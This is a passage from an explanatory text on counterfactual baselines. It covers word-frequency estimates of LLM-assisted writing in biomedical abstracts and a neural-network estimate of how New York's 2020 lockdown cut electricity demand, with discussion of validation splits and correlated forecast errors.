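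Other researchers generate their own LLM text, measure how its vocabulary differs from that of human writing, and look for the same difference in published papers. Their estimates depend on which models and prompts they choose. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two such studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated LLM use at 35 and 18 percent. Kobak and colleagues instead forecast how often people would have used each word without LLMs, which required no LLM text.

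### A forecast for each of 26,657 words

The study covers 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word and year, the frequency p is the share of that year's abstracts that contain the word at least once. "Delve" and "delves" count as separate words. The main analysis covers the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

The baseline for 2024 uses only two earlier years:

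expected frequency in 2024 = p(2022) + 2 × max[p(2022) − p(2021), 0]

The formula doubles the rise from 2021 to 2022 and adds it to the 2022 level, because 2024 is two years after 2022. If a word was in 10.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 10.4 percent in 2022, the forecast for 2024 is 11.2 percent. If the word became less common from 2021 to 2022, the forecast stays at the 2022 level. The formula leaves out 2023 because LLMs could already have influenced that year's abstracts.

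They then measured the excess in two ways:

- gap δ = observed frequency − expected frequency
- ratio r = observed frequency / expected frequency

A word expected in 0.1 percent of abstracts but found in 1 percent has a ratio of 10 and a gap of 0.9 percentage points. A word expected in 50 percent but found in 60 percent has a ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 10 points. The ratio therefore picks out rare words, such as "delves" (28.0), "underscores" (13.8) and "showcasing" (10.7), and the gap picks out common ones, such as "potential" (5.2 points), "findings" (4.1) and "crucial" (3.7).

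"Potential" shows how a gap leads to an estimate of LLM use. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, a blog post from July 2024, counted forms of the word in about 26 percent of PubMed's records for 2022. A gap of 5.2 points on a word that common is a ratio of only about 1.2, but with some 1.5 million new papers a year it means roughly 78,000 extra abstracts. Suppose a share β of all abstracts went through an LLM. Let m be the word's frequency in those abstracts, and h the frequency it would have had in them if the authors had worked without an LLM. Nothing changed in the other abstracts, so

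gap = β × (m − h)

Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so m − h is at most 1 and β is at least as large as the gap. If the forecast is right and only LLM use raised the word's frequency, authors used an LLM on at least 5.2 percent of abstracts in 2024. The true share is probably much larger, because an LLM does not put "potential" into every abstract it edits. If it added the word to one in five of the abstracts it edited, the same gap would imply a share of 26 percent.

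Combining words raises the lower bound on the share of abstracts edited with an LLM. The study forecast the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a set and subtracted it from the actual share, a method that does not require the words to be independent of each other. A larger set catches more LLM-edited abstracts, but it also includes more words that people use anyway, so the expected share approaches 100 percent and leaves little room for an excess. A set of 291 rarer words, each in fewer than 2 percent of abstracts, gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points. A separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Averaging the two gave an estimate that at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers, had been through an LLM.

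### Why two years and a straight line

A line through two points magnifies noise. If the yearly figures scatter randomly around a trend, the average squared error of a forecast two years ahead is 14 times the noise variance, compared with 2.8 times for a line through five years. But PubMed adds so many abstracts that chance has little effect on the figures for common words. With a million abstracts a year, chance shifts the yearly figure for a word found in 25 percent of abstracts by about 0.04 percentage points. The error of the two-point forecast is then only about 0.16 points, compared with a gap of 5.2 points for "potential".

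The larger risk is that a word's popularity changes direction or speed. A flexible curve could follow such changes in the past, but it could also shoot off like the polynomials fitted to German deaths, and nobody can check 26,657 plots for failures. Since the analyst is looking for the largest gaps, even a few dozen such curves would fill the top of the list. The short window also leaves more years for testing. The data begin in 2010, so the analyst could run the same rule for every year from 2013 on.

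The rule can give a wrong forecast for words whose use was already changing. If a word's frequency doubles every year, the forecast is half the actual figure, so the word shows a ratio of 2 even with no event. The error is much smaller at ordinary rates of growth. Growth of 20 percent a year gives a ratio of 1.08, and a word's frequency would have to multiply almost ninefold every year to match the ratio of 28 for "delves". If a word's frequency jumped only temporarily in 2022, the forecast is too high, which can hide a real excess.

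Falling words are also likely to get a forecast that is too high. Suppose a word fell from 12 to 11 percent and would have reached 9 percent by 2024 without LLMs, but LLMs kept it at 11. The measured gap would be zero. This is deliberate, to keep the estimates conservative. It makes the rule unsuitable for measuring words that LLMs avoid, because it would exaggerate their decline. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) think LLMs avoid "is" and "are", since both have been getting rarer in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv.

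### Ordinary years as placebos

Anyone who searches thousands of words for large gaps will find some. If the forecast failed badly for one word in a thousand, the list would contain about 27 false discoveries. To check for this, Kobak and colleagues repeated the search for each year from 2013 to 2023, so the ordinary years serve as placebo tests.

From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above 1 point. Some rare words had high ratios, such as "ebola" (9.9 in 2015) and "zika" (40.4 in 2017), but both followed real epidemics. The pandemic produced gaps of up to 6 points and ratios above 1,000 for words like "covid" and "lockdown". Those years confirm that the method detects a large event, though they are not placebos, because a real event occurred. The four most common pandemic words together had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021, about half the gap for LLM words in 2024.

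A word counts as excess in a given year if its gap is above 1 point or its ratio is above a limit, which is about 2 for the rarest words and lower for common ones. There were 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024. The authors set the limits so that most words in the years before the pandemic fell well below them, which partly explains the low counts in those years. The difference between 2021 and 2024 is better evidence, because the limits were the same for both.

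The kind of excess word also changed. All 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 were sorted, without looking at their year, into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably". About 407 were style words. Of those, 379 were on the 2024 list, and the other 28 or so were excess words only in earlier years. Two thirds of the 2024 style words were verbs, whereas new topics bring new nouns.

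A placebo year does not protect against changes in the data. PubMed abstracts often contain phrases such as "How to cite this article", which a journal may start adding in a particular year, and the search would then count their words as excess. The authors removed such text from 286,744 abstracts. In the preprint, they also discounted "mitogenome", an excess word in 2016, because most of its uses came from a single journal.

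The 13.5 percent figure also involves some circularity, because the words were picked for being unusually frequent in 2024, both sets were adjusted to get the largest gap, and the gap was then measured in 2024. The two sets share no words, but they come from the same search, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Still, ordinary years produced almost no style words, so luck probably adds little to the figure. Choosing the words in one year and measuring them in another is safer. Holzwarth and colleagues applied the 2024 list to abstracts from 2025 and found that almost all the words were still more frequent than before ChatGPT.

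### Fields, countries and journals

The authors applied the same two sets of words to parts of PubMed.

| Group of abstracts, 2024 | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Australia | about 5% |
| *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* | 7% |
| 31 specialised Nature journals | 10% |
| Computation and bioinformatics | about 20% |
| China, South Korea, Taiwan | about 20% |
| *Sensors* (a journal from the publisher MDPI) | 25% |
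| South Korean papers in *Sensors* | 34% |
| Computation papers from China | 41% |

These figures are hard to compare because each gap depends on m − h as well as on β. A British author who deletes "delves" from an LLM's draft lowers the British figure, even if she used the LLM as much as an author in Seoul who kept the word. Journals that publish quickly also show the effect of a new tool sooner. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true share across biomedicine is closer to their highest bounds, above 30 percent. They would be right if authors everywhere used LLMs about equally and differed only in how carefully they edited the output, but the word counts cannot establish that.

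### Other explanations for the new words

Liberman was sceptical of the first version of the study, which used data up to mid-2024 and put the bound at 10 percent. He pointed out that "explore" had been gaining on "investigate" in PubMed for about 25 years, for reasons other than AI. He also noted that forms of "delve" appeared in only 0.59 percent of records in 2024, so even if LLMs had written all of those, they would account for far less than 10 percent. The study gets its larger figure by combining hundreds of words, so the low figure for "delve" doesn't contradict it, but the result depends on the baseline being right for the set as a whole.

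Liberman's second Language Log post, *The evolving PubMed landscape*, showed that the mix of sources in PubMed was changing fast. StatPearls, a collection of medical reference articles, went from 54 to 1,004 of every 100,000 records between 2022 and 2024. The combined share of the four sources he checked grew by about 1.9 percentage points. Even if every added abstract contained a marker word and none of the displaced abstracts did, this growth would explain less than 2 of the 13.5 points. Liberman checked only four sources, but a changing mix of journals cannot explain a 25 percent bound within a single journal, *Sensors*.

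A shift in topics or fashions within journals is harder to exclude, and Kobak and colleagues admit that their method cannot separate causes that act at the same time. Other evidence points to LLMs. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), researchers had ChatGPT polish real abstracts from before 2023, and the resulting changes in word frequency correlated with those in real abstracts after its release. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, examined whether the words appear in the same papers. According to their abstract on the library-news site infoDOCKET, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. If each word had come into fashion separately, there would be little reason for the same papers to use both.

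Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, used a different baseline on the full text of papers from all fields. He assumed that the fastest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 would have continued in 2023 and 2024. He expected 848,699 papers in 2024 to contain at least two of eight marker words and found 1,580,170, a surplus equal to 12.2 percent of the year's papers. Gray also ran the method on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are not expected to overuse, and found a surplus of 0.6 percent. If the surplus in marker words came only from the database indexing more full texts, the colour words would have risen too. The 12.2 percent is close to the 13.5 percent for PubMed abstracts, but the two figures measure different things, so they agree only loosely.

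Authors may also pick up the words by reading LLM text and then use them when writing without an LLM. The gap would then include these abstracts, so it could no longer be treated as a lower bound on LLM use. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) reports that a group of LLM-associated words rose unusually sharply in conference talks as well as in abstracts, although speakers may have used an LLM to write their scripts. Kobak and colleagues expect imitation to be much smaller and slower than direct use. This assumption is plausible for 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release, but becomes less so with time.

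Some authors do the opposite and remove the words. Geng and Trotta found that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer in arXiv abstracts from April 2024, just after several papers had named them as signs of ChatGPT, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. They argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect abstracts, so authors must have reacted to the publicity. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer LLMs have also dropped both words. Both changes shrink the gap between observed and forecast word frequencies without reducing LLM use, so the estimate remains a valid lower bound but becomes less informative.

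### The estimate for 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues extended the method to the full text of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They replaced the two-year baseline with a straight line through 2018 to 2022, and they tightened the lower bound. Since m cannot be more than 1, the equation for the gap gives

β ≥ gap / (1 − h)

The word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, while the line predicted 33 percent. The old bound is the difference, 17 percent. The new bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 percent, because a third of the abstracts would have contained the word anyway and could not add to the difference. The authors searched for the set of marker words that gave the highest bound. In the best sets, almost every paper contains at least one of the words, so m is close to 1, and they treat the result as an estimate of β itself.

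| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A long section gives a writer more chances to use an LLM, so the study also compared random 255-word passages. It estimated that by December 2025, writers had used LLMs in 68 percent of passages from discussions and 32 percent of passages from methods sections.

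Dividing by 1 − h makes the result sensitive to the forecast. If 99 percent of papers contain a marker word, the estimated share of papers with LLM use is 80 percent when the forecast was 95 percent, and 75 percent when it was 96. The study therefore discarded sets of words with large standard errors. In a test on simulated papers, the procedure recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. That test did not check the forecast, because it took the human frequencies directly from simulated papers without LLM use.

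The simulation also gave all authors the same habits, and the new formula assumes they do. It uses the average h for everyone, but h should be the frequency for people who use LLMs. In 2022, 92 percent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a marker word, compared with 79 percent from elsewhere, where authors later took up LLMs more. The paper estimates 2025 LLM use at 37 percent in the first group and 72 percent in the second. The average, weighted by number of papers, is about 61 percent, but applying the same formula and words to all papers together gives 68 percent. The tighter figure can therefore be too high, unlike the simple gap, and the 89 percent for December 2025 may be slightly inflated.

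Surveys give some support to the general level of these estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70 percent of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, while the 2025 estimate was 77 percent of full papers. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that extending the trend line becomes harder to justify the further it goes past 2022, because researchers who read LLM text every day may start to write like it or deliberately avoid doing so. Their baseline for December 2025 is three years past the last data from before ChatGPT was widely adopted, and no one can check it against later human-written papers without first establishing which papers those are.

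## Electricity demand in New York under lockdown

The baselines for German deaths and for words in abstracts extended a past trend. Electricity demand needs a different kind of baseline, because the weather and the working week change it far more than most events would. To measure the lockdown's effect on demand in April 2020, an analyst has to forecast, hour by hour, how much electricity people would have used in that month's weather without the lockdown.

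New York reported its first case of covid-19 on 1 March 2020. The governor declared a state of emergency on 7 March, New York City closed its schools on 16 March, and a statewide stay-at-home order took effect on 22 March. Within weeks, the economist David Benatia had estimated the effect on electricity demand with a small neural network, a model that combines many predictors through a few simple intermediate calculations.

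NYISO, which operates the state's grid, already forecasts each hour's demand a day ahead. But its method uses recent demand, so within days its forecasts had fallen along with actual demand. In the week the schools closed, NYISO's typical error was only about half its usual size, although demand was 5 percent below Benatia's baseline. Subtracting NYISO's forecast from actual demand would therefore have missed most of the lockdown's effect.

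### What the network computes

Benatia had 60,207 hourly observations from 2013 to 15 March 2020, and 302 predictors for each hour. The predictors were temperature, humidity and wind speed from 19 weather stations, the price of crude oil, the price of natural gas at three trading points, demand two months earlier, and indicators for the hour, the day of the week and the month.

The network has one hidden layer of five neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all 302 predictors and passes it through a function s, which bends it. The forecast is a weighted sum of the five results:

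- neuron j: hⱼ = s(aⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼ₃₀₂x₃₀₂)
- forecast = b₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + b₅h₅

A common choice for s is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is near 0 when its input z is very negative and near 1 when z is large. If s were a straight line, the network would reduce to a linear regression.

Two neurons are enough to show how the bend helps. People use more electricity when it is hot and when it is cold, which no straight line can describe. Let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius, let one neuron compute s((T − 25)/3) and the other s((5 − T)/3), and suppose

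demand in gigawatts = 15 + 9 × (hot neuron) + 5 × (cold neuron)

At 15 degrees both neurons are near 0 and the forecast is 15.5. At 30 degrees the hot neuron is at 0.84, which gives 22.6, and at 0 degrees the cold neuron is at 0.84, which gives 19.2. A parabola can pass through the same three points, but the two curves diverge outside that range. At 45 degrees the network gives 24.0 because the hot neuron cannot exceed 1, while the parabola gives 40.5. Neither figure is very reliable, but the network's errors are bounded.

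The software starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data. Benatia randomly chose 70 percent of the hours, about 42,000, as training data. Another 20 percent formed a validation set, which analysts usually use to choose settings and to stop training before the network begins fitting noise. The last 10 percent were for testing, although the results table lists a test set of 3,500 hours, which is closer to 6 percent.

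The network's root-mean-square error on the test hours was 428.6 megawatts statewide, against 665.9 for NYISO's day-ahead forecast. Average demand is roughly 17,500 megawatts, so the errors are about 2.5 and 4 percent. The comparison favours the network, as Benatia acknowledges, because the network used the weather that occurred and NYISO had to use weather forecasts. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) examines a subtler version of this advantage, in which researchers test electricity-market models with weather-driven forecasts that came out too late for a trader to use. Recorded weather is the right input for a baseline, as it was for the kiosk, but the difference between the two errors reflects both the quality of the model and the quality of its weather data.

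### The estimated reductions

The table shows demand minus the baseline, in gigawatt-hours (GWh) per week, for the state and four of its eleven zones. The last row gives Benatia's standard error, which is the same for every week.

| Week in 2020 | State | New York City | Mohawk Valley | Millwood | Genesee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 March | −53.9 | −11.9 | −14.1 | −7.1 | +8.2 |
| 16–22 March (schools closed) | −141.1 | −56.2 | −23.3 | −3.8 | +1.6 |
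| 23–29 March (stay-at-home order) | −211.0 | −90.7 | −24.7 | −4.0 | −6.3 |
| 30 March–5 April | −194.5 | −105.5 | −11.9 | −7.8 | −4.4 |
| 6–12 April | −193.2 | −113.8 | −5.5 | −6.8 | −3.8 |
| Standard error | 19.4 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Under the stay-at-home order, demand was 7 to 8 percent below the baseline in the state and 10 to 13 percent below it in the city. Demand fell most on weekday mornings, by 17 percent in the city, and the morning peak came an hour and a half later, much as it does on a snow day.

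The estimated percentage reduction in electricity use was smaller over a longer period. *Reaching New Lows?*, a working paper by Benatia (2020), estimated a statewide reduction of 6.5 percent for 16 March to 31 May. The published version, by Benatia and Gingras (2023), covers March 2020 to February 2021 and estimates a reduction of 4.6 terawatt-hours, or 3 percent. New York City accounts for 4 of the 4.6 terawatt-hours, a reduction of 8 percent from its baseline. Some other zones used more electricity than forecast after the first lockdown, which Benatia and Gingras attribute partly to city residents leaving for less crowded areas.

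The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used a much simpler baseline in *Daily electricity demand in New York falls about 13% after COVID-19 mitigation* (2020). It compared each weekday in 2020 with the average of all weekdays from January to June of 2016 to 2019 that had the same mean temperature. From late March through April, statewide demand was about 13 percent below this average, while Benatia's weekday figures come to about 8 percent. A general decline in demand does not explain the difference, because EIA's numbers for January and most of February 2020 closely matched the historical average. A likelier cause is that a cool April day has hours more daylight than a January day at the same temperature, so a baseline that averages them will probably be too high for April. Benatia's network had month indicators to correct for this.

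Two reasonable baselines for the same grid in the same weeks differ by 5 percentage points. The standard error of 19.4 GWh, less than 1 percent of weekly demand, does not reflect a difference that large.

### Polynomials in weather and calendar variables

A regression can also capture the effect of heat and cold if the analyst adds the square of temperature as a predictor. To let heat matter more on humid days or weekday afternoons, the analyst multiplies predictors together. A full polynomial of degree d in p predictors contains every product of up to d of them, with repeats allowed. Including the constant, the number of terms is

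(p + d)! / (p! × d!)

A polynomial in ten predictors has 66 terms at degree 2, 286 at degree 3 and 1,001 at degree 4. With Benatia's 302 predictors, degree 2 alone gives 46,056 terms, more than the about 42,000 training hours. Infinitely many sets of coefficients could then fit every training hour exactly, and least squares provides no way to choose among them. Some terms are redundant, since the square of a yes-or-no indicator equals the indicator and "9 a.m. times 10 a.m." is always zero, but dropping them removes only a few hundred. The network has only 1,521 weights because it applies a nonlinear function to five weighted sums of the predictors instead of giving every pair of predictors its own coefficient.

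The usual remedy is to use fewer predictors. Readings from nearby weather stations are highly correlated. In *IISE PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge 2025*, Roy, Pyltsov and Hu (2025) found that a single weighted average of the readings from five sites kept 99 percent of their variation. Ten well-chosen predictors may therefore contain most of the information in all 302, and the analyst then only has to choose the degree.

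Held-out error can make that choice. For least squares with independent errors, tested on days with weather like that of the fitted days, the expected squared errors are approximately

- in-sample: misfit² + noise² × (1 − terms/days)
- held-out: misfit² + noise² × (1 + terms/days)

Misfit is how far the best polynomial of a given degree lies from the true pattern. Suppose an analyst forecasts daily demand from ten predictors. The noise is 2 percent of demand, and the misfit is 3.5, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 percent for degrees 1 to 4. These values are invented, but the term counts are exact. The table gives root-mean-square errors as a percentage of demand.

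| Degree | Terms | In-sample error, 2,500 days | Held-out error, 2,500 days | Held-out error, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 66 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 286 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 1.6 | 2.4 | no unique fit |

In-sample error falls with each increase in the polynomial's degree, as it did for German deaths. Held-out error is lowest at degree 3 with about seven years of data and at degree 2 with less than a year and a half. The difference between degrees 2 and 3 is small in both cases, so using the simpler quadratic loses little accuracy.

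Hourly data make the sample look larger than it is. Benatia's 60,207 hours come from about 2,500 days, and hours in the same day have the same weather and much of the same error. Using 1,001 terms would add only about 2 percent to the squared error if every hour were an independent observation, but 40 percent if each day counted as one observation.

### Networks and regressions in other load studies

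Benatia's first study compared the network only with NYISO's forecast. The closest case to a comparison between a network and a regression is López Prol and O (2020), *Impact of COVID-19 measures on electricity consumption*, which covers six European countries and three US states, including New York. Their regression predicts daily consumption from the maximum temperature, its square, a holiday indicator, and sine and cosine waves for the weekly and yearly cycles. It also includes terms for short-run fluctuations that persist from one day to the next.

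They fitted this regression and three other models to data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on the whole of 2019. One of the others was a neural network with one hidden layer that used past consumption, temperature, the day of the week and holidays. The network was the most accurate where consumption was most irregular, but the regression was the most accurate in most places and not far behind in the rest. The regression's average error ranged from 2.7 to 4.3 percent across the nine places, or to 4.6 percent in the published version, *Impact of COVID-19 Measures on Short-Term Electricity Consumption*. Benatia's network had an average error of less than 2 percent, even though it forecast single hours, which are normally harder to predict than daily totals. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the models and places differ. The tests also differed, since the regression was tested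 on a year outside its training data and Benatia's network on scattered hours within the years it was trained on.

Roy and colleagues used two years of hourly demand from PG&E, a Californian utility, with temperature and sunlight at five sites, all supplied by the contest named in their paper's title. They compared 12 types of model, fitting a separate model for each hour of the day. The table gives the average percentage error of four types. The last column gives the error over both years, measured with a rolling-origin test.

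| Model | Fit on year 1, forecast year 2 | Fit on year 2, forecast year 1 | Rolling-origin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | 6.9% | 5.7% | about 37,000% |
| Simple neural network | 5.6% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Transformer | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| XGBoost (a tree model) | 5.5% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, was less accurate than a polynomial in both tests that held out a full year. TimeGPT, a large forecasting model already trained on other data, had an error of more than 14 percent. Roy and colleagues attribute these results to the short record and the small number of predictors, which left the larger models little to learn from.

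The rolling-origin test reversed the ranking. A related measure that caps each miss at 200 percent gives the polynomial an error of 14 percent, so at most 7 percent of its forecasts can have been wildly wrong, and the rest were ordinary. But those few ruined the average, and one of them would ruin a baseline summed over a month. Most of the 12 models did worst on the first stretch, when they had the least data. A model fitted mainly to winter and spring would then have had to forecast summer heat, and a polynomial extrapolates badly in temperature as well as in time. New York's seven years of data cover every season many times, so a moderate polynomial would have been much safer there.

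In *The impact of COVID-19 on household energy consumption in England and Wales*, Zapata-Webborn, McKenna and colleagues (2023) fitted a neural network, a tree model and an elastic net (a regression that shrinks or drops weak terms) for each of 508 homes. For each home, they kept whichever model was most accurate on pre-pandemic data. The median monthly error for electricity was 3.86 percent and the median bias was 0.21 percent.

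Electricity use in these homes was 7.8 percent above the baseline in the first year of the pandemic and 2.2 percent above it in the second. Gas use, measured in 326 homes, was 5.7 percent above its baseline in the first year and 0.2 percent above it in the second. The first-year effects are far larger than the bias, but the second-year gas effect is about as small as the bias (−0.10 percent), so it is indistinguishable from zero. The rise in household use partly offset the drop in offices and shops, which helps to explain why New York's statewide reduction was so much smaller than the city's.

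Another design trains one network on many places at once. *Causal Effect Estimation with Global Probabilistic Forecasting* (Prasanna, Grecov and colleagues, 2022) trained a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past hours forward, on Australian states and European countries together. The network forecast the range of likely demand instead of a single value. In the first lockdowns, low levels of demand often fell more than the peaks while the average hardly moved. In New York, by contrast, the largest reductions came during the day, as EIA's *Daytime electricity demand in New York City most affected by COVID-19 mitigation* (2020) also found.

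### Test hours between training hours

Benatia's random split has the same weakness that the kiosk example showed for neighbouring days, and hourly data make it worse. With 70 percent of the hours in the training set, 91 percent of test hours are next to at least one training hour. The chance that a test hour has no training hour from its own day is about one in a trillion. The test therefore measures how well the network fills gaps in days that are mostly in its training data.

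How much a random split inflates a model's test score depends on how well the model can exploit neighbouring data points. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) measured this effect using data recorded every second from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Under a random split, all six models did about as well on the test data as on the training data. When the researchers trained on the earliest 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest, the tree models' test results fell far below their training results. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) treats a random split as a best case that systematically inflates the score, and holds out whole states or whole storms instead.

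A network with five neurons is too small to memorise individual days, so it probably gained less from the leak than the ship's tree models did. It could still pick up the date from oil and gas prices, because a particular combination of them occurs in only a few weeks of the seven years. The prices can therefore help the network match the level of demand in those weeks.

A random split also hides drift, which may matter more. Suppose demand had been falling by 0.5 percent a year for seven years, say because of more efficient lighting, and the model predicted the average level throughout. Its forecasts would be about 1.75 percent too low for 2013 and 1.75 percent too high for 2020. A random test set contains hours from every year, so these errors would cancel and the measured bias would be zero, but the baseline for March 2020 would still be too high by about 47 GWh a week. The network had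 no indicator for the year. Demand from two months earlier gave it some information about the current level, but the random test can't show whether that was enough.

A rolling-origin test with one-year forecasts would be better. The analyst could add up the forecast errors over each held-out week. The average of these weekly totals would show any drift, and their spread would give a standard error for the quantity the study reports.

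### Predictors that the pandemic changed

Benatia described all 302 predictors as unaffected by the lockdown, but this is not true of oil and gas prices. In March and early April, oil was 45 percent cheaper than in February and natural gas 22 percent cheaper. Part of this fall came from the pandemic, which had cut air and road travel around the world. The baseline therefore estimates how much electricity New York would have used without a lockdown, but with fuel prices partly lowered by the pandemic.

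The resulting error could be positive or negative, and its size depends on what the network associated with cheap oil between 2013 and 2020. An analyst can check for it by refitting the model without the prices. Benatia and Gingras went further and used only weather and time variables. Their estimates put weekday daytime demand in the first six weeks 17 percent below the baseline in the city and 10 percent below it in the state. The first network had estimated drops of 16 to 17 percent for mornings and afternoons in the city and 9 to 11 percent in the state, so including the prices probably caused little error.

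Demand two months earlier is a safe predictor only early in the lockdown. For 12 April, the last day in the first study, it dates from mid-February, before the lockdown began. By late May it comes from the lockdown itself, so the baseline would begin to include the effect it is used to measure. This is one more reason why the full-year study needed different predictors.

Wholesale electricity prices also fell during lockdown, even though the retirement of one of the two reactors at the Indian Point nuclear plant that spring pushed them up. Subtracting observed prices from a forecast would have combined the effects of lockdown, cheap fuel and the retirement. Benatia and Gingras instead modelled how suppliers set their offers and simulated each change separately. They estimated that day-ahead prices fell by 15 percent from March to July and would have fallen by a further $1.50 per megawatt-hour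 if the reactor had stayed open.

### The week before the measures

From 9 to 15 March, before the schools closed, actual demand was 53.9 GWh below the network's forecast, a reduction of almost 2 percent. This is 2.8 times the standard error, so it is statistically significant by the usual rule. But Benatia drew the training set from data that included these hours, so the network had largely been fitted to the week it over-forecast.

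People may have begun staying at home early. New York declared a state of emergency two days before the week began, and EIA found demand falling below its own baseline from the end of February. But New York City accounted for only 22 percent of the 53.9 GWh reduction, compared with 43 to 59 percent under the stay-at-home order. Early caution also cannot explain the differences between zones. In Millwood the reduction was 7.1 GWh before any school closed and 6.8 GWh in the third week of the stay-at-home order. Genesee's demand was 8.2 GWh above its baseline, or four standard errors. The gap was more than two standard errors in five of the eleven zones, and chance would normally produce at most one gap that large.

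The standard errors themselves are the likeliest explanation. The variance of a sum of forecast errors is

Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

If neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, their covariances are positive and the total is much less certain than it would be if the errors were independent. Benatia allowed for this within each day by using the test set to estimate how the 24 hourly errors vary together. But the calculation treats each day as independent of the next, even though errors can persist for days because of weather that the model handles badly, a closed factory or a baseline that is slightly too high.

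The table shows how much this matters. The first row uses the hourly test error of 428.6 megawatts, and the second uses Benatia's published figure, which implies a standard error of 7.3 GWh for one day. The other rows keep that daily standard error but assume each day's error is correlated with the previous day's.

| Assumption | Standard error of a weekly total | 9–15 March (53.9 GWh), in standard errors | 6–12 April (193.2 GWh), in standard errors |
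|---|---|---|---|
| All hours independent | 5.6 GWh | 9.7 | 34.8 |
| Days independent (Benatia) | 19.4 GWh | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between days | 30.3 GWh | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Correlation of 0.8 between days | 41.1 GWh | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| All seven days miss by the same amount | 51.3 GWh | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The lockdown reductions are significant in every row, but the reduction before the measures is no longer significant once the correlation between days reaches 0.5. Under the correlation assumed in the last row, the standard errors are 2.6 times Benatia's, and all eleven zones fall within two standard errors for the week of 9 March. Strong correlation between days is therefore enough to explain the odd results in Millwood and Genesee, without any early change in behaviour.

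If the 53.9 GWh was a constant weekly error in the baseline, correcting for it lowers the reductions in the lockdown weeks to between 139 and 157 GWh, or 5 to 6 percent of demand instead of 7 to 8. Over a full year, this error would add up to 2.8 terawatt-hours, more than half of the 4.6 in Benatia and Gingras's estimate. Their network uses different predictors and may not have the same error, but the comparison shows why a long event period requires a baseline with very little bias.

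### Correcting the forecast with its last errors

Correlated errors widen the interval, but they also help predict later errors. If the forecast was too high yesterday and errors persist, it is probably too high today. Gonçalves and Ng (2024), in *Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable*, use this to improve the baseline. They split its error into two parts. The first comes from estimating the model with limited data and shrinks as the pre-event record grows. The second is what the model leaves out during the event period, and more past data does not remove it. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the first part, although the second accounts for most of the error in long records like New York's.

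Their correction adds a fraction of the last pre-event error to the forecast:

corrected forecast, h periods ahead = forecast + ρₕ × (last observed value − last fitted value)

ρₕ is the correlation between errors h periods apart, estimated from the pre-event period. The correction reduces the variance of the forecast error from γ to γ × (1 − ρₕ²). If errors one period apart have a correlation of 0.8, it removes 64 percent of the variance one period ahead. It removes less at longer horizons because the correlation fades. The method works with any model that estimates its target consistently, including neural networks and regressions. It uses only errors from before the event, so the event does not affect the baseline.

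In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, the correction reduced the average squared error one period ahead from 0.14 to 0.05, as the formula predicts. In a second set, the errors depended on the previous two periods, but the correction used only the last one. The squared error still fell from 0.43 to 0.06, so the correction can work without an exact description of how errors persist. The gain can be small in practice. When Gonçalves and Ng used data on 16 other countries to estimate how West Germany's economy would have grown without reunification in 1990, the corrected growth rates differed only slightly from the uncorrected ones.

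Suppose New York's last forecast error before the schools closed equalled that week's average of −7.7 GWh a day, and that errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8. The correction would lower the baseline by 24 GWh over the first week and by 5 GWh over the second. The estimated reduction for 16 to 22 March would shrink from 141 to 117 GWh, and the estimates for later weeks would barely change.

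The correction improves the estimate only if the −7.7 GWh was forecast error. If New Yorkers were already staying at home, the shortfall was part of the pandemic's effect, and the correction would subtract a real reduction from the estimate. The analyst could instead use the last error from late February, before EIA saw demand begin to fall. But with a correlation of 0.8 between one day's error and the next, less than 1 percent of that error would remain three weeks later, when the schools closed, so the correction would be close to zero.

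## Air pollution during lockdowns and traffic rules

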